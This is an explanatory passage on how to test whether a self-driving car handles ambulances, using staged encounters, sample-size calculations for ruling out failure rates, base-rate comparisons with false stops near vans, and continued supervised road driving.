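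Testers can set up encounters with ambulances instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. If the car fails in at least a fraction f of these encounters, the probability that it passes n independent tests is at most (1 − f)ⁿ. The tester can choose n large enough to make this less than 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Staged encounters needed, with no failures | Ordinary drives needed to meet as many ambulances |
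|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | about 29,000 |
| 1% or more | 299 | about 299,000 |

If the car fails once, ruling out a 10% failure rate takes 46 encounters instead of 29. The tester should choose the number of encounters in advance, because continuing until the results look good makes the test too easy to pass. The runs also need different ambulances, speeds, lanes, weather and background noise, in proportions that resemble real traffic, rather than 29 repeats of one encounter.

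Testers then need to combine this result with how often ambulances appear. If one drive in 1,000 includes an ambulance, a 10% failure rate means one missed ambulance per 10,000 drives. Vans are far more common, so even a small error rate around them matters. If the car passes one white van on each ordinary drive and pulls over needlessly 1% of the time, it will make about 100 needless stops over the same 10,000 drives. This error rate is easy to measure in ordinary driving because every drive provides a test.

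Staged tests cover only hazards that someone has thought of, so after the car passes them, supervised driving should continue on ordinary roads, with varied routes and different supervisors. When a drive reveals a new kind of error, the tester can add that situation, paired with a harmless look-alike, to the staged tests.
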